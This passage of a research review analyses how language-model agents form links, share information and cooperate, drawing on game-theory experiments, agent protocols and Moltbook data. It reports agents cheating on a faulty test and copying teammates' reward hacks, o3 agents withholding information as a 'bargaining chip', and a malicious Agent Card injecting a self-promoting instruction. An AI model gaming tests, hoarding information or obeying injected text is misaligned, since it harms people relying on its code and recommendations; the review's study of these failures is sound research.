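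The second game has no linking cost. Agents form groups by mutual choice, and each contributes between 0 and 1 to its group. The game multiplies the group's total by a factor, 1.5 in the paper's example, and splits the result equally. Each unit an agent contributes returns 1.5 to that agent if it is alone, but only 0.75 if it is in a pair. In a single round, the only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to stay alone and contribute 1. This also gives the highest welfare, so the price of anarchy is again 1.

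The models' groups achieved between 44.5% (GPT-4o) and 87.7% (OpenAI's o3) of the maximum welfare. The ratio of maximum to actual welfare was therefore 2.25 for GPT-4o and 1.14 for o3. Total payoff is proportional to total contributions in this game, so these percentages are also the average contributions. They do not show whether agents joined groups but held back, or stayed alone and contributed too little.

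Groups did far worse in a version of the first game with unequal agents and a limit on effort. No model's group reached more than 3.3% of the best possible welfare. DeepSeek-V3's group reached 1%, although its efforts almost exactly matched what the researchers calculated to be optimal for the network it had formed. The choice of links is therefore a likely cause of the low welfare, along with any gap between the effort that is best for an agent and the effort that is best for the group.

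Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, partly by rewarding it for choosing the links that o3 chose. Training raised its score in the public goods game from 0.10 to 0.25. But its score fell from 0.08 to 0.03 in the eight-agent game where no link is worth forming, so copying o3's links evidently did not teach it when a link is worthwhile.

### Forming coalitions

Some agents work in separate teams instead of forming individual links. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3. One agent at a time could move to another group, for up to 30 rounds. A grouping counted as Nash-stable if no single agent preferred to move.

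| How agents chose | Runs that ended stable | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| random assignment | 28.3% | 58% |
| direct question | 41.8% | 72% |
| step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 75% |
| prompts about skills, gaps and coordination costs | 73.2% | 81% |

With the last kind of prompt, mixed teams were less stable than single-model teams but more accurate, probably because their members had different strengths. Teams of only Claude agents were stable in 81.2% of runs and had 74% accuracy, while teams of only GPT-4 agents were stable in 78.5% of runs and had 76% accuracy.

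The researchers measured stability by asking every agent at the end of each run whether it would prefer another group. Under the paper's payoff formula, however, the only stable arrangement is for all six agents to work alone. A group's value is the average, over the three skills, of its best member's score, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × size^1.3, and the members split it equally. By this formula, even the weakest agent earns 0.51 alone, while no agent can earn more than 0.19 in a group of two or more.

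If every way of dividing the agents were equally likely, random assignment would produce that arrangement in about 0.5% of runs (1 in 203), but the reported rate is 28.3%. The rates therefore measure how often agents stopped asking to move, whether or not they could still have gained by moving.

They are still useful for measuring whether a network becomes stable. When asked the same question again, agents gave the same answer 64% of the time with the direct question and 86% with the most detailed prompt. Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends more on this consistency than on choosing well. An agent that keeps preferring the wrong group stays where it is, while one that changes its mind gives the others a reason to move too.

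They also estimate that agents need a payoff difference of about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3 to choose reliably. Below that, choices were close to random. This threshold is the ε of an ε-equilibrium, and it is large here, at more than a quarter of what these agents would earn alone. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more precise.

### Whether copies of one model can settle who pays

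In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on games that resemble the dispute over who pays for a link. The players in each game were copies of one model. They were told only that the other players were running the same model, and each made a single choice without communicating. A score of 0 means they did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, where all players use the same strategy. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst.

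The strongest models did well in pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. The other eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They did best when both copies gained from making the same choice, because identical reasoning leads them to the same answer.

Deciding who pays requires the copies to make different choices. The closest games to this in the study are anti-coordination, where both players gain by choosing differently, and chicken, where each would rather hold firm but both lose badly if neither gives way. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination, and most scored near 0 in chicken.

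GPT-5.6 Luna's high score in anti-coordination is surprising at first because two copies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities differ at most half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. To score much above 0, the copies need something that tells them apart. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no such signal, but the copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and their positions in the payoff table may have been enough. A convention based on agents' names would give deployed copies a similar cue.

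For the link between two agents at c = 0.2, a score of 0 would correspond to the mixed equilibrium, which has a price of anarchy of 1.11. For a pair that scored −0.5, the best possible welfare would be 1.25 times the actual welfare. If both copies always pay, they waste one fee but do as well as in the mixed equilibrium. If neither pays, the score is −1 and that ratio rises to 1.44. Copies that cannot tell themselves apart should therefore lean towards paying when links are this cheap.

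Results were much worse in groups of four to six, divided into two teams. Sinishaw and colleagues left out Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna because of the cost, so these results cover only the smaller models. In the game closest to choosing one member to pay or to produce information for everyone, the highest effort can benefit both teams, but each agent's own effort reduces its payoff. When agents had two actions to choose from, the best model scored 0.00 and the others scored lower.

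The smaller models did better in the game where both teams had to reach a target number of contributors, much as agents in the split-key game need enough links to assemble the key. Every model scored above 0 in this game with two actions, but its worst equilibrium may be one where nobody contributes, which would be easy to beat. With three actions, scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.24 in this game, and nearly all were at or below 0 in the others.

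Agents that need several others to act must predict what those others will do. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) studies this problem in a setting with network effects, where joining is worth more if others join too. The agents disagreed about how many would join, and their expectations departed systematically from the equilibrium prediction. In the split-key game with ten agents, such disagreement could be enough to leave the network empty, because each outer agent has to be almost certain that the others will pay.

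### Repeated play

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn from each other's choices, and their instructions strongly affect whether they reach an equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro play a game where two sellers choose how much to produce. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If both produce only 3.75 units, each earns 28.1, but either could then gain by producing more.

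Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round reached the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over several rounds changed their output slowly, and their final output depended on their first choices. When the researchers also explained how both agents could gain by producing less, the agents cooperated. In one run, each was producing 3.75 units by the fifth round.

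Cooperation weakened near the end of a ten-round game, when one agent raised its output to 4.5 units in round nine and 5.25 in round ten, leaving the other little or no time to retaliate. Cooperation also broke down when one agent valued the market much more than the other did. In larger groups, agents that could see only the total output behaved erratically, even though the total is all they need to calculate their profit.

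Whether behavior counts as cooperation again depends on whose payoffs are included. In another game studied by Yao and colleagues, agents bid for shares of a resource. Two agents that value it equally can cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1 and still get half each, which raises each agent's profit from 0.5 to 0.9. The operator that collects the bids loses exactly what they gain. The known guarantee for this game, at least 75% of the best outcome, is about the resource's value to its users, and by that measure the equilibrium was already fully efficient.

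Language-model agents can also steer less flexible opponents. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports that when language-model agents faced sellers that followed a simple rule for undercutting rivals, the agents set high prices and the sellers then responded to them. An adaptive agent could similarly exploit one that always pays for links, for example by waiting for it to pay.

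### Bounds for agents that miss the equilibrium

The sellers in Yao's study earned more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium, while the agents in both of Zhang and colleagues' games lost welfare even though the price of anarchy was 1. Because these agents, like people, can depart from equilibrium, a bound on the worst equilibrium does not limit how much welfare they can lose.

Some bounds, however, hold under much weaker conditions than equilibrium. The general bound for agents with fixed information holds whenever no agent does worse than it would without paying for links, regardless of how the agents chose their links. An operator that knows the agents' payoffs can check this condition without working out an equilibrium. The bound also holds under the weaker condition that the group's total welfare is at least that of the empty network.

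Without that condition, the loss has no such limit. In the ten-agent game with independent information and c = 0.5, welfare would be −21 if every agent paid for links to all nine others, compared with 19.5 for a star. An operator could prevent this by cancelling an agent's links whenever their cost exceeds their benefit.

Trivedi and colleagues give a similar guarantee for their bidding market. Whichever agent wins a prompt, welfare is at least the value of the lowest bidder. If all the agents would do about equally well on the prompt, little welfare is lost even if they bid badly. But their stronger guarantees assume equilibrium bidding.

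Results showing no welfare loss are more fragile, because they depend on agents forming every worthwhile link. At c = 0.3, the price of anarchy in the ten-agent game is 1 if only pure equilibria are counted, but an agent in the empty network can gain at most 0.105 by forming links. If agents overlooked gains below 0.15, the threshold that Guo and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 in their own game, the network could stay empty. The best possible welfare would then be 3.07 times the actual welfare, still within the general bound of 3.46.

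## Experiments on how language-model agents use shared and unshared information

Language-model agents can violate two assumptions found in most models of link formation: that agents make full use of the information they get through a link, and that more information never does harm. An agent may fail to mention the fact its partner needs, or the partner may misread it. Agents that watch each other may also copy behaviour that leaves the whole group worse off.

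### Facts that only one agent holds

Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks to test how well groups pool information. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows point to a wrong answer, and the facts only one member knows point to the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of language models.

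In one task, four agents choose between three evacuation sites. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent has one further fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
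- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, so North Hill, which still has a driveway, is the right choice. The information is synergistic because a high river or a release of water alone might not close the bridge. The agents do not know that their information differs.

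Across 15 models, groups that discussed the tasks chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 21.7% before discussion, 67.1% after it, and 98.1% with all the facts, so discussion produced about 59% of the improvement that full pooling would have. In the split-key game, where the whole key is worth 10, an agent that expected to get 59% of that value would pay at most 5.9 for the last link, so the star would no longer be an equilibrium at a linking cost of 6.

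People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, while agents that had all the facts reached 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap between accuracy before discussion and accuracy with all the facts for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

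The agents' errors came mostly from failing to share facts rather than from failing to reason about them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time after ordinary discussion and 92.6% of the time when the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message. Telling agents to share everything worked less well, with 46.7% accuracy in a test on three tasks. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, although only five tasks had groups of seven.

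HiddenBench is a deliberately hard test. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at most 20% of the time before discussion. In ordinary work, the facts everyone knows will often point to the right answer.

In one procedure, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80%.

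Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, added a controller, a program that decides after each message who speaks next and what to ask. It might ask the agent that has said the least for a new fact, or ask the agent that disagrees most with the group to explain why. Across 12 models, average accuracy was 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order and 83% with a controller that followed simple rules. For 11 of the models, the best controller matched or beat agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them.

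The size of that improvement is uncertain because the controllers were probably tested on a smaller set of tasks, which may have been easier or harder. Their accuracies are all multiples of 1/45, while those of the fixed order are multiples of 1/195, which fits 65 tasks run three times. The method also adds many model calls because it tries every possible next step before choosing one. The controller acts as an operator for the whole group, and rival companies' agents would not have such an operator unless they agreed on one.

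Groups can also give redundant information too much weight. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports that a model deciding for a group gave more weight to facts labelled as known to more members. A link that only repeats what an agent already knows could therefore do harm by strengthening a wrong conclusion.

Links that deliver less than their full value can also raise the price of anarchy. In the ten-agent game with independent information, a first link is worth 0.405, so at c = 0.3 the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1. If agents got only half the benefit of what they received, the first link would be worth 0.203 and nobody would buy it. The empty network would then be an equilibrium. Its welfare would be 6.93, compared with 12.76 for a star, so the price of anarchy would be 1.84. The general bound of 3.46 would still hold, because poor communication lowers the best possible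 welfare but not what an agent has on its own.

### When communication improves answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that discussion cannot add information about the answer when all agents have the same evidence, but notes that it can still help by giving the models more computation. A fair comparison therefore requires giving agents that do not communicate as much computation as the group.

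*Debate or Vote* (2025) allows a comparison of single agents, debate and voting on 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that a single agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate itself therefore made the group less accurate. Across nine studies, communicating groups scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below baselines that sampled several answers or matched the group's budget. In these studies, a link between agents with identical information often slightly lowered performance, even before counting the resources it used.

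When agents have different evidence, what they need to exchange depends on how the pieces of evidence combine. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this with small open models in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* In one task, three agents each had a separate, unreliable sensor reading about the same machine. Each agent only had to report its estimate of how likely a fault was, and a formula could combine the reports without losing information.

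In another task, one agent had the specifications of what a customer ordered, and another had the specifications of what was delivered. If there are two equally likely types of connector, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it is given, as in the exclusive-or example. Across 60 cases that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while sharing the specifications gave 60. A company that lets its agent share conclusions but not the underlying data could therefore lose much of the value of a link when the information is synergistic.

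A link can also deliver more if the receiver asks a question first. In a third task, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. When messages were limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), the pair answered all 100 cases correctly if the first agent sent its code, but only 74 if the second sent as much of the manual as would fit. Writing the manual more compactly removed the difference. Even an agent that received a complete 1,024-entry manual answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until Chu and Shen let it reason for longer.

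Agents can learn to communicate less when communication benefits them less. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduler for groups of three agents. In each round, an agent could send messages, receive them, work alone or switch itself off. The training rewarded the team for correct answers and penalised it for the tokens it used.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, groups of agents running GPT-OSS-120B scored 46.7%, compared with 20.0% for a single agent. On 250 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the groups scored 43.2% and a single agent scored 42.4%, a difference of two questions. Agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose to switch off 4.2% of the time on HotpotQA and 21.3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

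The researchers conclude that communication helps when agents have complementary evidence. However, they count a task as having information to gain if groups beat a single agent by more than sampling noise, so the conclusion is partly true by definition. Groups running GPT-OSS-120B also gained 26 points on Beyond-AIME, a set of competition math problems where no agent needs a fact that only another has. The single agent answered directly and used fewer tokens, so extra computation could explain part of the gains. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some further support for the conclusion. In its experiments, communication helped when the receiver's own view lacked useful context and had mixed effects otherwise.

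The scheduler's agents all worked for the same team reward, so their choices are closer to a planner's than to those of self-interested agents.

### Withholding information when sharing is free

An agent may also keep information to itself. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this strategic when the agent gains from it at the expense of the group, as a firm might by hiding data from a competitor. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents withhold information even when they gain nothing by it.

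Ten copies of one model each started with a different part of a set of 100 pieces of information. Each task needed four pieces and earned $10,000 for the agent that completed it. A public directory showed who had each piece, requests and replies were free, and agents kept any piece they sent. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

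The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why groups fell short. The table shows the tasks completed by five of the eight models, as a share of the program's total.

| Model | Agents ask and reply | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
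| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 agents did almost perfectly when a program sent the replies, which shows that they could request information and complete tasks. They did badly when they had to send the information themselves. In about 39% of their private notes, they mentioned withholding or bargaining, and in one note an agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no such reasoning.

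Unwillingness to share is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95% of requests when they chose what to ask for, yet completed far fewer tasks when a program made the requests. They may have coped badly with the number of requests. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Sending information doesn't affect the sender's revenue. If agents cared only about that revenue, always sharing and never sharing would both be equilibria. The group would complete almost no tasks if agents never shared, so the price of stability would be 1 and the price of anarchy practically unlimited. This problem doesn't arise in the models of link formation, where linked agents share automatically by assumption.

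A small payment for sharing would remove the worst equilibrium. In the experiment, paying agents $1,000 (a tenth of a task's value) for each piece of information they sent nearly tripled the number of tasks the o3 groups completed, to about half of the program's total. Explicit instructions to send information on request raised the o3 groups' output by 83%.

Telling agents to act strategically may matter less than expected. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) compared the length of agents' private notes with that of their public messages. Strategic instructions increased the difference by less than one word, though the difference grew when the information was more complex. Length is a crude measure, because a short message can still contain the most important fact.

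### Links that lower welfare

A link can make the group worse off even when it works as intended. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten agents, all running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, play six games for 20 rounds. An agent normally saw only its own history and a summary of the group's last result. After the first round, a manager could add free links that showed an agent the past actions of particular others, but not their payoffs.

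The researchers ran 1,080 episodes, 12 for each combination of game and network. The networks ranged from no links to all 90 possible links. Welfare is the sum of payoffs, with later rounds counting slightly less.

| Game | What is best for the group | Welfare, no links | Welfare, 90 links | Trend as links increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | everyone switches to an untested option that pays more | 1,823 | 2,031 | up |
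| Sum-guessing | guesses add up to a hidden number | −8,640 | −5,665 | up |
| Stag hunt | all ten choose the risky option | 2,082 | 2,408 | not significant |
| Public goods | everyone contributes | 9,299 | 5,514 | down |
| Threshold public goods | contributions reach a target early | 3,628 | 2,793 | down |
| El Farol | six of the ten go to a bar | 192 | 125 | down |

In the first three games, the choices that attract an individual agent are broadly good for the group. More links raised welfare in two of these games and made no clear difference in the third. In the other three, agents can gain by free-riding or by crowding a shared resource, and more links lowered welfare. The decline was uneven in the threshold game, where welfare fell to 3,057 with about 40 links, recovered to 3,572, and then dropped to its lowest level with all 90.

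Ilami and Heydari attribute these effects to copying. In five of the games, agents moved towards the past actions of the agents they observed, but in El Farol they moved away from those actions.

In the public goods game, each token an agent contributes returns 5 tokens to the group but only half a token to the contributor. The game's formula implies that the average contribution fell from about 13 of 20 tokens with no links to about 6 with all links. The highest possible welfare is about 12,830, so the ratio of highest to actual welfare rose from 1.38 to 2.33. The ratio would be 5 if everyone contributed nothing, which is the equilibrium for self-interested agents in a single round. The agents cooperated more than they would at that equilibrium, but the links moved them closer to it.

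In the El Farol game, each agent that goes to the bar earns 10 if fewer than seven go and loses 2 otherwise. An agent that stays home earns 1. The best possible welfare is about 821. In the mixed equilibrium where all agents go with the same probability, each agent's expected payoff is the same as staying home, and welfare is about 128. The fully linked agents did about as badly, with a welfare of 125.

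The layout of the links also affected welfare when copying was harmful. Ilami and Heydari arranged 40 links in four ways. In the three games with free-riding or crowding, the worst layout was two groups joined by a single bridge, where welfare was 13% to 33% lower than in the best layout. The layout made no significant difference in the two coordination games and changed welfare by less than 2% in the bandit game. The researchers suggest that each group settled into its own harmful pattern and that the bridge carried too little information to correct it. In many evolutionary models, by contrast, tight groups protect cooperation.

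These results come from one small model, and El Farol is the only crowding game. The manager also chose the links, so the study does not show which ones the agents would have formed. If each agent had taken every free link, all 90 links would have formed, and the price of anarchy from linking alone would have been at least 1.69 in the public goods game, 1.54 in El Farol and 1.30 in the threshold game.

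When links do harm, for example by spreading tips that lose value when others receive them, the best network may have fewer links than the equilibrium network. Subsidizing links or sharing their costs would then make the loss worse.

The general bound also fails here, because an agent can no longer protect its payoff by refusing to pay for links. In the public goods game, an agent without links still loses if the others observe one another and contribute less.

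Suppose ten agents each have a payoff of 1 without links. Each can form links that give it a net gain of 0.2 but reduce the other nine agents' combined payoff by 0.5. All ten will form links, so each ends up with 0.7 and the price of anarchy is 1.43. If the harm is 1.1, each ends up with 0.1 and the price of anarchy is 10. In both cases the price of stability equals the price of anarchy, because every agent gains by linking whatever the others do. An operator would have to forbid the links or charge each agent more than 0.2 for them. Starting the agents without links would not help, because they would still form them.

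### Cheating that spreads between agents

Links between agents can also spread rule-breaking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

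Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The team experiments, which varied what agents saw, support the explanation that cheating neighbours caused this difference, though the comparison alone does not prove it.

Vaid did not vary the number of links, but if 5% of agents cheat, an agent with one randomly chosen neighbour has a 5% chance of being linked to a cheat, while an agent with six has about a 26% chance of being linked to at least one. Each new link therefore adds to the risk, even when most agents are honest.

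Cheating spread somewhat less in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other (26%, compared with 34% in random networks), though the study had little power to detect a difference. This result is compatible with the losses that Ilami and Heydari found in their two-group network. Tight groups may help to contain cheating that starts from one planted agent, as it did here, but free-riding can start in every group at once, so separating the groups does not keep it out.

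Labelling cheats as rejected gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the large networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents warned about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

The harm also depends on which model receives the information and on how long the effect lasts. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule when it moved on to a second problem.

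These links may have negative value only to the people who rely on the code. If an agent's payoff depends on passing the tests, a neighbour's cheat is useful information, and the agent might even give something up for the link. A price of anarchy calculated from the agents' own payoffs would then count the spread of cheating as a gain.

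## What deployed agent networks show

In most models of link formation, each agent chooses its own links, but people make much of that choice in the agent networks now in use.

Sometimes one operator designs the whole network. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) timed messages in one such system in *The Cost of a Hop*. One agent handles transcribed speech, the next picks relevant Reddit forums and the last searches them. The price of anarchy does not apply here because the agents do not choose whom to pass results to, so any loss from a poor layout is the designer's mistake.

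In other cases, separate developers connect their agents through a shared protocol. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) compares three protocols. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects two agents directly, ANP lets agents find each other across organisations without a central directory, and BCS coordinates all participants through a central service.

Agents seem to have the most freedom on Moltbook, a social network where they post and reply to one another. Even there, instructions from their owners and the platform determine much of what they do.

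### Making a link under Agent2Agent

Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, more than 150 organisations now support it. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe how a link forms:

1. A provider publishes an *Agent Card*, a file that lists its agent's skills and how to connect to it.
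2. A user gives a task to an orchestrator, an agent that delegates work, along with the addresses of one or more providers.
3. The orchestrator fetches the providers' cards and its language model reads them.
4. The orchestrator decides which agent to use and sends it the task.
5. The chosen agent does the work and returns the result.

A2A does not specify how to find providers. Their addresses can come from a registry, a known website or the orchestrator's settings, so people often draw up the list the agent chooses from.

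The public part of this network is small. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Their search would have missed agents that companies list only in private registries.

Forming a link uses tokens and time, and sometimes costs money. For more than 95% of the cards, the text relevant to an orchestrator fits in 6 kilobytes, or roughly 1,500 tokens. Comparing ten candidates could therefore take up to 15,000 tokens before any work begins. None of the card's 14 standard fields is for a price, but *Anumati* (2026) notes that an extension called the Agent Payments Protocol lets agents advertise that they can handle payments.

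Sinha and colleagues found that a simple step between two A2A agents took about 30 to 70 milliseconds. With the standard software, opening the connection took most of that time. The full sequence took 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, mainly because the language model was slow. Each test ran on a single computer, so distant servers would probably add to the delay.

Keeping a connection open makes later requests faster, so an A2A link has a small setup cost plus a cost for each request. In most of the models, however, a link has a fixed cost c no matter how much an agent uses it.

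Links also create a security risk because the orchestrator's model reads text that a stranger wrote. Two reviewers judged 27 of the 310 cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for an agent called Einstein, included the instruction that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain requests.

Screening cards with a language model reduces the risk but can block useful links. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 untrustworthy cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones (5%). Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the harmless cards.

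### Who links to whom on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers its first three and a half days, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers its first 40. Both measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if a few have nearly everything.

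| | Holtz | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that posted or commented | 6,159 | more than 120,000 |
| Concentration (Gini) | 0.84 for posts and comments | 0.78 for posts, 0.94 for votes received |
| Reciprocity | 19.7% | 3.3% |
| Median time to first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |

Reciprocity is the share of reply links that go both ways. On human platforms, it is usually between about 20% and 70%.

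In Holtz's Moltbook data, the median agent received replies from six others but replied to one. The mean was 11.7 in both directions, so a small number of agents must have replied to many others. Links on Moltbook were therefore concentrated more among senders than receivers, whereas agents in the laboratory chose popular partners, which concentrates links on receivers.

If a reply counts as a link that the replier pays for, the busiest agents resemble the centre of a centre-paid star. But a reply costs almost nothing and may bring the replier no information. Some of the concentration came from automated spam. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened.

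People steered much of this activity. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files owners use to set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by the timing of their posts. An agent that runs on a schedule posts at regular intervals, and prompts from its owner make the timing irregular. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence.

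These shares are uncertain because Moltbook shut down for 44 hours during the study. Li's measure of irregularity is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by the average interval, and a score above 1 suggests human influence. An agent that posted 20 times, every four hours except one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.5 unless the calculation left out the gap.

The platform's own instructions also affected what agents did. Most agents fetched a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Posts per day halved after a redesign of the checklist in March. Moltbook also influenced who met whom, since 85.9% of first contacts in Li's study came from new posts in the feed. The resulting network is therefore weak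 evidence of which partners agents would choose for themselves.

### Repeated messages and redundant information

Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. Holtz also attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven texts, but the counts listed for them add up to only about 7.5%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than 80% of the web links agents shared led back to Moltbook rather than to outside sources.

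This suggests that many links on Moltbook carried little new information, but it does not measure redundancy in the sense of joint entropy. Although messages that were not duplicates had few words in common, they could still have made the same points. A message can also be new to the platform but already familiar to the agent that reads it.

The evidence from Moltbook also does not show that agents would spend much to get redundant information, because reading a duplicate there uses only a few tokens and the agents earn nothing from knowing more.

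Agents with the same owner may also have much of the same information. If the ten agents in the earlier example were five pairs of copies, they would hold 5 distinct units instead of 10, and the general bound on the price of anarchy would fall from 3.46 to 2.58. Counting each copy as a separate agent would also weight an owner with 88 agents 88 times as heavily as an owner with one.

### Companies that turn agents away

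The best-documented disputes over access involve AI agents that visit shopping websites rather than agents that connect through A2A, but they still show what happens when one side wants a link and the other does not.

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity not to use its AI products in the Amazon store. The assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, which made it harder to block. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against hacking.

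Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that a district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out. In August, the Ninth Circuit overturned that order in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was using the assistant as a tool to access Amazon's computers. The court limited its decision to the facts of the case and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court left the ruling in place in September.

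Amazon then relied on those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity.

Amazon gave several reasons for keeping these agents out. It told the court that Perplexity's assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and could create security risks. The judges found the evidence for both harms weak. Amazon also said that Muse did not identify itself, bypassed personalised recommendations and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had said that Muse could not see passwords.

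Perplexity said instead that Amazon was protecting its income from advertising and from selling customers additional products. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, likewise writes that retailers such as Amazon want to keep control of human attention, which they can sell to advertisers. Shopify, an e-commerce company, gave Muse access.

eBay also began blocking some agents, including Muse. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, describes a customer who had used Muse for weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale, until it could no longer retrieve them. eBay's user agreement already banned agents that place orders without human review, but Muse had only been browsing. An eBay spokesperson called the company's approach to outside agents selective.

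In these cases, one side refused consent. Muse's users wanted access, and Amazon and eBay denied it. In the opening example, by contrast, the lender could have had a link to the insurer's agent but chose not to pay for it. The difference affects the remedy, because a subsidy to the agent that wants the link does not help if the other side still refuses.

Paying for access might help when a company refuses it. Suppose access is worth 3 to an assistant's users and costs the retailer 2 in lost advertising. A fee between 2 and 3 would leave both sides better off. If the retailer would lose 4, no fee could satisfy both, and refusing access would be efficient.

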